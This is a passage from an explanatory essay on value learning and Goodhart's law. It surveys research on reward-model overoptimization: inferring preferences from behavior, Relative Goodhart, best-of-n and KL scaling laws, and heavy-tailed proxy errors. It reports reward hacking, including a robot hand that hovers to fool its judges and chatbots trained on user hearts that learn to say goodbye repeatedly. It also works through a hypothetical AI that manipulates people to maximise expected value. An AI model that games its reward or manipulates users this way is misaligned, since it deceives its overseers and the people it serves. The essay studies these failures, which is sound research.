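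A realistic explanation is probably longer. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include the size of this bias and of hundreds of others. It also has to specify which behavior counts as a bias, and people disagree about that. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same actions, and even one person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic explanation is longer, since they can't write it down and measure it.

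They also admit that simplicity depends on the programming language, and that the right explanation would be the shortest in an odd enough language. But whoever chose that language would be building the answer into it. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

People nevertheless judge one another's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption, that people are not anti-rational about everything, is easy to state and rules out the complete reversal. It does not settle whether the tea drinker acts out of habit. Cases in which ordinary, sensible motives conflict are harder still. In the paper's example, Alice has a strong poker hand, her opponent Bob is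 betting confidently, and she decides to call. She may want Bob's money and think, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, and call because his confidence makes her think that she will lose and flatter him. In this hand, winning has exactly opposite values under the two motives.

Seeing how Alice reaches her decision might show what she wants. If she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when her chances are good, she is after the money. If she estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad, she is after Bob. But an observer who looked inside her brain would still need to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob. Asking Alice would require assuming that she answers honestly and knows her own motives.

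The theorem therefore makes precise the point that an AI that infers values from behavior needs a theory of how the two are related. A language model may learn people's normative assumptions from their writing, which could be very useful, but treating those assumptions as correct would still be a choice. The theorem shows that behavior alone can't reveal people's true values, not that they have none.

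### Goodhart's law without true values

Charlie Steiner goes further in his essay series *Reducing Goodhart*. Humans are physical systems, and any statement about what they want depends on some model of them. One model describes a reluctant addict as wanting heroin, another as wanting to be free of it, and both can fit all the facts. According to the last essay, *Goodhart: Endgame*, even complete knowledge of someone's brain would allow different conclusions about what that person wants.

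Steiner uses the term Absolute Goodhart for the usual picture, in which the AI's estimate U has to match a fixed set of true values V. Value learning then fails by definition, because the target is nearly infinitely small, any miss is a disaster, and if people have no V there is no target. Steiner had set out to write about AI designs that escape Goodhart's law, but came to think this framing made the task impossible from the start.

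Relative Goodhart replaces V with other reasonable models of what people want:

| | Absolute Goodhart | Relative Goodhart |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for judging a learned model | The one true set of values | Other reasonable models of the same people |
| What strong optimization does | Makes the world good by U and bad by V | Makes the world good by one model and bad by others |
| What success requires | An exact match | Values somewhere in the range that people would accept as theirs |

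The old examples still work without the assumption that people have true values. Under nearly every reasonable model of the people who built the boat-racing agent, they didn't want it to circle in a lagoon, so talking as if they had true values does no harm there. The assumption matters in larger and stranger cases, where models that give the same answers about everyday life give different ones.

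To show how an AI could handle disagreement among its models, Steiner imagines one with ten models of what someone likes to eat. Nine rate a certain meal 2 out of 10, and the last rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so an AI that averages will serve this meal over one that all ten models rate at 9. An AI that gives more weight to the low ratings will serve the other meal. Steiner argues that averaging would be correct if exactly one of the models were true and the AI didn't know which. But if they are all just ways of describing a person, the AI can combine them however people would want it to, and most people would not want it to trust the model with the extreme rating.

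Steiner uses the term meta-preferences for preferences about preferences, such as how people want an AI to interpret them. For example, someone who likes both dancing and sugar doesn't want an AI to conclude that they should stay at home forever eating sugar. The AI has to learn these meta-preferences from people too, so the method refers to itself. Steiner accepts this circularity and thinks that people may want an AI to reason about them in a certain way without having a deeper justification for it.

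On this view, an AI could still fail in several ways. It might model people in a way they would object to. It might settle conflicts between models badly, for instance by breaking every tie in favor of whichever answer produces more paperclips. Or it might push the world into a condition where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. For that reason, Steiner believes that nothing wonderful is hidden in such conditions.

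Armstrong and Mindermann's paper contains an example of this last failure. An AI can change what a person does through manipulative advertising, drugs or worse. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a manipulated person truly wants whatever they now pursue, and that manipulating someone is worth 2,000 if this is true and 0 if it isn't. Honest help is worth 10 either way. Manipulation is then worth 20 on average, so an AI that picks the option with the highest average will choose it, although it is 99 percent sure that manipulation doesn't help at all. An AI that looked for broad agreement among the models would choose honest help.

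### Proxies for proxies

The blogger nostalgebraist, quoted by Kaj Sotala (2020) in *nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law*, noticed a related difficulty in explaining why Goodhart effects are bad. The explanation always ends up relying on a claim that the results were worse, but any standard precise enough to settle that claim will have Goodhart problems of its own. Suppose Alice's cautious strategy earns more money than Bob's attempt to calculate the perfect one. That would prove caution better only if money were the true goal, in which case maximizing money would be fine.

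Abram Demski agreed in the comments. He suggested that whenever people write down a "true goal" and a "proxy", they have probably written down two proxies of different quality. They can keep writing better proxies, or give up and try to manage without a written function. Demski thought the second was possible because many intelligent processes are not best understood as maximizing something. He also saw nothing wrong with a function that approximately represents someone's preferences, as long as the person doesn't hold on to it after those preferences change.

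Another commenter objected that Goodhart's law concerns goals that exist but are hard to measure. A charity might reduce the official number of COVID-19 cases by bribing people not to report them, but its donors know that they want fewer actual cases. Sotala answered that fewer cases are probably a means to something else, such as preventing deaths or helping society, and that this chain of goals eventually leads to something that isn't well defined. The donors can see that bribery fails on every plausible account of what they want, so they don't need a complete theory of the good to reject it, but they would need one to decide what an all-powerful charity should do with the world.

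David Manheim, who co-wrote the four-part classification of Goodhart effects, thought some of these cases shouldn't count as Goodhart effects. A child in a candy store with one dollar wants everything and will be unhappy with any purchase. No measure could lead to a better choice, because the child's wishes can't all be satisfied. An AI faces a version of this problem whenever it tries to serve a person or a society with incompatible wishes, and a more accurate model of those wishes won't make them compatible.

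### Does a wider target make AI safer?

Steiner's view removes one reason for pessimism, because if people have no exact values, then failing to match them exactly can't be what makes an AI dangerous. It also gives engineers something they can calculate. An AI can check whether several learned models disagree about a plan, and hold back if they do, whereas nobody can measure the distance between a learned model and V.

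How much danger remains depends on what kind of error the AI has made. With a larger target, small differences in emphasis are acceptable, such as a little too much weight on comfort relative to adventure. A model that wildly overrates a few bizarre outcomes would still miss, because no reasonable account of human values would rate those outcomes so highly. Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about errors of this second kind.

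Comparing models catches such an error only if they don't all share it. If OpenAI had trained ten reward models on the same judgments of the same camera images, all ten might well have rewarded the hovering hand, and their agreement would not have been evidence of a grasp. The comparison needs at least one model that represents where the hand really is, and someone has to decide to include this model and exclude the fully anti-rational reading. Steiner leaves that decision to people's meta-preferences, but the AI must learn those from evidence too, and an error in learning them would still be an error in T.

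People who reject Relative Goodhart can still follow its advice. Someone who firmly believes in true values can treat a rating of 1,000 out of 10 as a sign that a model has broken. Armstrong recommends caution when candidate goals disagree, yet still hopes to give an AI a utility function. The absence of true values also doesn't make caution right by itself, since Steiner regards caution as one more thing that people happen to want.

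Steiner does not present the series as a solution, and tests some existing proposals against it with mixed results. Careful supervision works as long as the supervisors understand what the AI is doing. If trainers reward dolphins for each piece of trash, the dolphins may learn to tear it into smaller pieces, and the trainers can then inspect the whole pool before giving a reward. Supervising an AI this way becomes much harder when its plans are too complicated to inspect. An AI that imitates human reasoning would inherit much of people's good sense about extremes, but its behavior might stop reflecting that good sense if it were made much faster and more capable.

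A reader pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. Steiner would trust a good AI to look at the truly strange possibilities and avoid them. That works for a world designed to produce absurd evaluations, but it helps less with one that is merely new, where some of the models will conflict because they represent the world in different terms. To compare them, the AI would have to translate human preferences from one description of the world into another, which Steiner lists as an unsolved problem.

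## What happens when a learned model of preferences is optimized

Yudkowsky expects strong optimization to find whatever errors a learned model of values contains, while Grace expects more data to make those errors small. Both could be right, in which case it matters whether learning improves faster than optimization finds the remaining errors. Since 2022, researchers have studied this by training reward models on varying amounts of data, searching harder and harder for high-scoring answers, and checking how good those answers actually are.

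### A large reward model in place of people

Checking the answers would normally take a huge number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better. They kept a tenth of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

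As optimization continued, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one. For best-of-n, the gold reward R closely followed the formula

R = d(a − b × d)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. R is measured relative to the original model's average, so it starts at zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after trying up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

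The slope of the best-of-n curve is a − 2bd, so the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). It returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice as far out and therefore at four times the KL divergence. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25:

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL divergence, in nats | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
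| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

With these numbers, most of the benefit comes from the first 16 answers, and it takes millions more to lose it all. If a better proxy halved b, the peak would be twice as high and would come at about 24 million answers instead of 150.

For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gold reward returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out, at 7.4 times the KL divergence. (Gao and colleagues don't expect this formula to hold very close to the start, where it would make the slope infinite.)

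### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so their peaks were higher and came later. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the proxies, but going through the same comparisons four times did not.

Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the language model whose answers they were optimizing. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is evidence against the idea that a more capable system exploits a proxy sooner, but it is weak because there were only two sizes, each task ended after a single answer, and neither model was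 capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

In these experiments, the usual penalty on KL divergence raised the proxy's score at any given KL divergence, but not the gold reward. Its effect was much like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Engineers also can't find a safe KL divergence for one method and apply it to another. Some changes to a language model increase the divergence without affecting either reward, while a tiny change in the right place can greatly alter the model's behavior. When Gao and colleagues measured optimization by the proxy's score instead, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

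Regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall in gold reward, because with independent, normally distributed noise, the answer with the highest proxy score still has the highest expected gold reward. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the two constants to different effects. The proxy's score rises roughly in proportion to d, and the amount by which a falls short of that slope reflects regressional Goodhart. They think b mostly reflects extremal Goodhart, as optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. On this reading, larger proxies have smaller values of b because they score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

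The noise has to be independent of quality for this argument to work. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that if the noise is largest for the worst answers, even normally distributed noise can eventually make best-of-n do worse than choosing at random. The same thing happened in Yudkowsky's example of five good options and five much noisier bad ones. (Errors that are occasionally enormous can also cause a fall.)

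### How much data a wider search needs

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. If engineers train a reward model on M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K, the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of N answers is about σ√(2 log N) better than average, a gain that grows very slowly with N. A system with a KL budget of K can do about as well as picking the best of e^K answers, so it gains at most σ√(2K).

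The data set a second limit. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, so the system can't do better than to pick the best of those 2M. The full bound is

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons gets within a constant factor of this limit, even if the judges sometimes make mistakes.

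In this theory, searching harder than the data can support neither raises nor lowers the true reward. The proof uses a proxy that equals the posterior mean of the true reward, so even after the proxy is maximized, the true reward matches its prediction on average. A trained reward model may not equal the posterior mean, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold reward fell as optimization continued.

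To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward across all values of n.

With error-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in this peak. When about a third of the labels were wrong, it accounted for 95 to 96 percent. A curve proportional to M fit far worse. The results were similar when best-of-n was replaced with an idealized form of reinforcement learning, which gives each answer a weight that increases exponentially with its score.

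If the gain is exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases it by only about 11 percent. Doubling the gain achieved with 30,000 comparisons would take 30,000⁴ comparisons, or about 8 × 10¹⁷. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the percentages in the experiments can differ from these.

The formula also suggests how fast data must grow to keep up with optimization. Sampling ten times as many answers in best-of-n adds about 2.3 nats of KL divergence. To raise the limit set by the data by the same amount, engineers need about ten times as many comparisons, or about a hundred times as many with the particular set of comparisons used in the proof. Better learning can therefore keep up with a wider search, but it requires far more data, and each tenfold increase in both answers and comparisons brings a smaller improvement than the one before.

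Several parts of this remain uncertain. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fits about as well as one based on its square root. Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M at the best value of n but did not fit M and K together. They also used the gold reward to find the best n, but engineers don't have a gold reward in practice. Engineers who stop too late get less than the formula predicts, however much data they have.

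### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, making the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether removing the reward model avoids overoptimization, using DPO and two similar methods on language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models summarized Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged whether their summaries were better than human-written ones.

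As the models moved further from where they started, their win rates rose and then fell, much as with a separate reward model. When the constraint on KL divergence was weak, most training runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The largest model was less prone to this than the smallest, and IPO was less prone to it than the other two methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well.

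DPO has no separate reward model, but it still contains a reward. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula and treats an answer's reward as proportional to the logarithm of how many times more probable training has made it. The comparisons don't determine this reward for answers they don't include. Suppose there are three possible answers and two comparisons, one favoring the first answer over the second and the other favoring the second over the first. The model minimizes DPO's training loss if it gives the first two answers a probability of 50 percent each, but it can do so equally well by almost always giving the third, which appears in no comparison.

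Rafailov and colleagues also corrected for these methods' tendency to produce longer and longer answers. The correction changed the curve but did not prevent the fall, so length was not the only flaw that training exploited. They concluded that the accuracy of a model's hidden reward in predicting people's choices was only weakly related to the quality of its summaries.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

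In newer systems, the reward model is often a language model that reads two answers and writes which is better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares two kinds of judge for creative writing, one that gives its verdict immediately and one that reasons first. The judges have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The gold model has 32 billion and learned from Reddit votes on stories.

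On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the judges that answered immediately. But when the researchers used the judges to train other models to write, the judges that answered immediately produced the better writer in seven of eight comparisons, according to the gold model. Further training also raised one reasoning judge's accuracy from 79 to 82 percent, but the judge then trained a worse writer than it had before.

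Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the model they were training. Larger writers also reached higher peaks, but with a reasoning judge they peaked sooner. The largest writer, with 8 billion parameters, peaked after about 130 training steps, the 4-billion-parameter writer after about 320, and the two smallest near the end of a run of about 460 steps. Gao and colleagues had found no such effect, so whether more capable models exploit a proxy sooner may depend on the kind of judge and the training method.

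The gold model's ratings are doubtful here. In one setting, 94 percent of its top-rated stories began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues used a different language model to compare the two kinds of writers, it picked the ones trained by the immediate judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. The two kinds of judges were also trained differently, so the experiment can't show whether the reasoning caused the difference.

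There is a simple reason why average accuracy might be misleading. Best-of-n mostly selects answers near the top of the proxy's ranking, which contribute little to an average. Suppose answers in the lower half of the ranking are correct 40 percent of the time, those in the upper half are correct 70 percent of the time, and the top 1 percent are an exception, correct only 20 percent of the time. An answer drawn at random is correct 54.5 percent of the time. Without the exception, it would be 55 percent, a difference few tests would detect. Best-of-n gives very different results:

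| Answers per prompt (n) | Chance that the pick comes from the top 1 percent | Chance that the pick is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 54.5% |
| 4 | 4% | 66% |
| 64 | 47% | 46% |
| 256 | 92% | 24% |

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) describes this kind of rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-n. Gui and colleagues prove a more conditional result. Best-of-n can get worse as n grows only if, over some range of proxy scores, higher-scoring answers are worse. The closer that range is to the top, the more answers it takes for the decline to appear. A flaw confined to the top one in a thousand answers has little effect until n is around a thousand, so a test with 100 answers can't rule it out.

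### Correct answers and real people

Most of these results depend on a gold reward that is itself produced by a model. Gao and colleagues give sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48, and best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes, which it scored 0.55. Anyone relying on the gold reward would conclude that the extra search improved the answer. A gold model may also share the proxy's mistakes, and the experiment would then understate overoptimization because it couldn't detect them.

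Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks with answers that a computer can check, in mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They used a public collection from 2024 with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the answers that the reward model ranked in the top eighth were at least as good as average. The six exceptions were all in programming.

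One of those reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, did best with two answers and had lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy by 32. With three others, best-of-n reduced accuracy from the start, and the worst of them lost 17 points. In a separate test on mathematics with up to 256 answers, four reward models showed no clear decline as long as they were given the question in its usual format. Overoptimization is therefore far from universal at the modest levels of search that people often use. But 32 answers is a very light search compared with Gao and colleagues' 60,000. Gui and colleagues also found that ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as their own measure at predicting which reward models would fail, so average accuracy isn't always as misleading as in the example above.

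The same problem affects robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers systems that turn images and instructions into movements. As the number of candidate actions grew, the selected actions increasingly had predicted scores that were too high. Choosing actions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, helped only modestly. No single setting was best at both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations for every type of error.

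For many tasks only people can say whether an answer is good. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used existing datasets in which several people had rated the same summaries, translations or stories. One person's rating, or a language model's, served as the proxy, and the human ratings that remained served as the truth. The researchers gradually gave more weight to items with high proxy scores and predicted the average human rating with the formula

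gain = A × √KL + B × KL

Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n has the same form, with a in place of A and −b in place of B. After fitting A and B to 30 percent of the items, Choi and colleagues predicted the gain on the rest to within 4 to 17 percent on average, depending on the dataset.

The agreement is less significant than it looks. Choi and colleagues derived their formula as an approximation for very gentle optimization and tested it mostly up to a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, and up to 0.2 on some of the data. Best-of-2 alone usually reaches 0.17 to 0.19 nats. Their results show that human ratings improve predictably at first, but they can't show whether or where the ratings begin to fall.

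Companies with many users can test much stronger optimization. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The engineers trained reward models on people's preferences and on users' behavior, improved the chat model, and repeated the process with new data. After the public launch, they tested eight versions, each in a seven-day trial with randomly selected users. Seven improved both of Meta's measures of how much people used the characters. The eighth did not, although the engineers had validated each version before release with checks that included their reward models.

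Even a reward model that predicts its target well can cause trouble. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's assistant would respond to a message with a heart. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the assistant had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users actually gave hearts. The researchers then trained new versions with different amounts of weight on this prediction, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on real users:

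| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

The optimization led people to give more hearts. But the version with the larger weight scored lower on helpfulness, according to a reward model trained on experts' preferences. Han and colleagues also found that optimizing too strongly for hearts produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so saying goodbye was a way to get one.

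In Yudkowsky's terms, the estimate U was close to the formal target T (hearts), but hearts were not what the company or its users really wanted. More data about hearts would have made the predictions more accurate without removing the reason for the farewells.

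## When small errors in a learned value model become large harms

The worst results in the experiments on reward models were clumsy stories, wrong answers and chatbots that said goodbye too often. Yudkowsky worries about much larger harms, so he has to explain why a nearly correct model of values could lead to a terrible outcome. Researchers have proved several theorems about when this happens, under quite different assumptions, some of which fit learned values better than others.

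### Values that the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose proxy objective includes only some of them. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, so eventually the robot can raise one feature only by lowering another.

In their main example, the designer of a recommendation system cares about ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that no feature can fall below 0:

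| | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 each | 6 each | 4 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot keeps optimizing past the best point because the proxy can still go up. Whenever an omitted feature is above its minimum, the robot can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value.

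How bad this is depends on how low that value can go. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example in which true value is happiness plus beauty, and the two can take any values x and y for which 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best possible world has about 3.3 of each, for a total of 6.6. If the proxy counts only happiness, the result depends on the floor under beauty:

| Lowest possible beauty | Final happiness | Final true value |
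|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| −10 | 4.3 | −5.7 |
| −100 | 4.3 | −95.7 |

The robot gives up 100 units of beauty for less than 0.1 units of happiness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalizes this. The theorem assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, as tends to happen when features have diminishing returns. Under that assumption, optimizing any proxy that omits a feature eventually drives true value below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough.

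Neth objects that the result depends heavily on the proviso. If beauty can't fall below 0, someone who starts with 2 units of each feature ends up slightly better off, with true value rising from 4 to 4.2. The theorem's main condition also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, though proxies can still do harm in that case. Neth proposes a simpler condition: some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every possible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's. When this condition holds, fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. For example, a university department that counts publications may gain by accepting slightly less significant papers, but no number of papers makes up for having none that matter. Neth's condition requires only that people can rank outcomes, not that they can put numbers on them. Like the original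 theorem, it concerns the long run and does not show how soon the harm begins.

These results apply to a learned model of values only if it ignores some feature completely. Suppose the recommendation system's learned model includes all four features but gives diversity and well-being too little weight. At 80 percent of the correct weight, the system ends with a true value of 19.9 out of a possible 20. At 10 percent it reaches 15.5, compared with 14.1 when it ignores them. In this example a moderate error does little damage, and learning from people's judgments is a good way to pick up features nobody thought to list. But a model can't learn about a feature that never varied in the evidence or that the judges don't perceive, as when the people judging OpenAI's robot hand couldn't see depth.

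Even a small reward for the wrong thing can cause large harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) concerns proxies that reward a step toward a goal as well as the goal itself. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100, but the agent then needs about 1,000 steps to get back into position, so it earns about 0.1 per step. If the proxy also gives 1 point for every step spent just short of the goal, the agent earns about ten times more proxy reward by waiting there forever. The error at each step is only 1 percent of the goal's value, yet the agent never reaches the goal. Learned rewards may be especially prone to this error. A person who compares two short clips may prefer the one in which the agent is about to succeed, and a reward model trained on that preference can end up rewarding closeness to success for its own sake.

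### How rare the largest errors are

A model that covers everything people value will still assign the wrong value to some outcomes. The harm depends partly on the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Errors of ten standard deviations practically never happen in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, but are merely unusual in a heavy-tailed one.

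Suppose true value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy adds an independent error with the same mean and standard deviation. The table gives the true value to expect from an option with a given proxy score. (The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled.)

| Proxy score | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
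|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

If a proxy's errors are normally distributed, a score of 20 most likely comes from a true value of about 10 and an error of about 10. If the errors are heavy-tailed, that score is far more likely to come from an ordinary true value and one enormous error. The two proxies are equally accurate overall, and the heavy-tailed one looks at least as good up to a score of 3. With normal errors, fewer than 2 percent of options score above 3, so an ordinary test would probably miss the difference.

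In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization becomes useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that if true value lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law (a common kind of heavy tail), true value first rises with optimization and then falls back to its average.

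The fall occurs because, when errors follow a power law, those that exceed a higher threshold tend to exceed it by more. A worthless option needs a larger error than a perfect one to reach a high score. With one such power law, among options that score at least 10, the worthless ones average 16.7 and the perfect ones average 16. Choosing the highest scores therefore favors the worse options.

For errors like these, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how selective an optimizer can safely be. If the proxy and the true value have a correlation of 0.9, the optimizer shouldn't narrow its choice beyond the top 49 percent of options. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 percent. Safely taking only the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995, which few learned models reach.

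The estimate is too pessimistic if true value also has a heavy tail. In one of their examples, the rule of thumb would set the limit at choosing the best of 256 options, but harm began only at about the best of 4 million. If the tail of true value is heavier than the tail of the errors, very high scores become excellent evidence of quality. This might be true for an AI that searches for cures, since a few discoveries are worth far more than the rest.

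The worst case arises when the errors depend on true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but have the heaviest tails for the worst outcomes. As a result, optimization makes the expected outcome worse without limit. A learned model could plausibly have this pattern of errors, since its training data contain few catastrophes to learn from.

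### Rare jackpots and the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the usual penalty on KL divergence can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. A model can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while its answers are no more useful than before.

A model can raise its average proxy score by behaving normally nearly all the time and very occasionally giving an answer that the proxy overrates enormously. Suppose it does this just often enough to raise its average score by at least 10. The chance that the proxy overrates one of the original model's answers by more than t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case below and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

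| Error in the rare answers | How often the model gives them | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With a heavy tail, the strategy incurs a smaller penalty as the rewards it targets get larger. With a light tail, the original model gives such answers so rarely that making them even slightly common always incurs a large penalty. Kwa and colleagues also prove that in the light-tailed case, gradually relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit, provided that errors are independent of true value and true value has no maximum.

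Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also used an automated search to find texts that the larger reward model would overrate. Giving the best of these texts in 1 percent of answers would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible texts, but texts with extreme scores are at least not easy to find for these reward models. The theorem also shows only that the harmful strategies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase the proxy score and the KL divergence together.

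Kwa and colleagues suspect that the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the proxy's errors depended on quality. In their example, quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores answers exactly right when their quality is below −1 or above 1, but its errors on the mediocre answers in between have a standard deviation of 2. An answer that scores above 6 is then over a million times more likely to be a mediocre one the proxy overrated than one whose quality is above 6. So even light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of quality can make extreme scores nearly useless as evidence of quality.

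### Low error on ordinary behavior

Training makes a reward model accurate on average over the kinds of answers in its data. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much this guarantees. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the original language model. They prove that for any method of choosing answers, there are cases in which it falls short of what was achievable by at least

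¼ × √(C × ε²)

The coverage coefficient, C, measures how far a better way of answering departs from the original model's usual answers. If the better way is to pick randomly from the best 1 in 10,000 of the original model's answers, C is 10,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reward model with a typical error of 0.01 can then cause a loss of 0.25. If the better way only requires the best 1 in 100, the loss from the same error in the bad case is at least 0.025.

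A reward model with a small typical error can still lead to a worthless choice. Suppose a model scores answers from 0 to 1 and is exactly right about 9,999 in 10,000, but gives a perfect score to the remaining one, which is worthless. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.01. But if we sample 100,000 answers and pick the one with the highest score, the sample will almost certainly include several worthless answers with perfect scores. If no correctly scored answer has a perfect score, we will pick one of the worthless ones.

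Huang and colleagues designed an alternative to best-of-n that discounts high scores on very rare answers. On grade-school mathematics problems, its accuracy held up as the number of samples grew, while best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell. The method is still subject to the bound, which applies to every way of using the same reward model. A later paper, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), disputes their use of mean squared error because doubling every score changes the error but not the answer that best-of-n picks. It still finds that best-of-n can fail when n is large.

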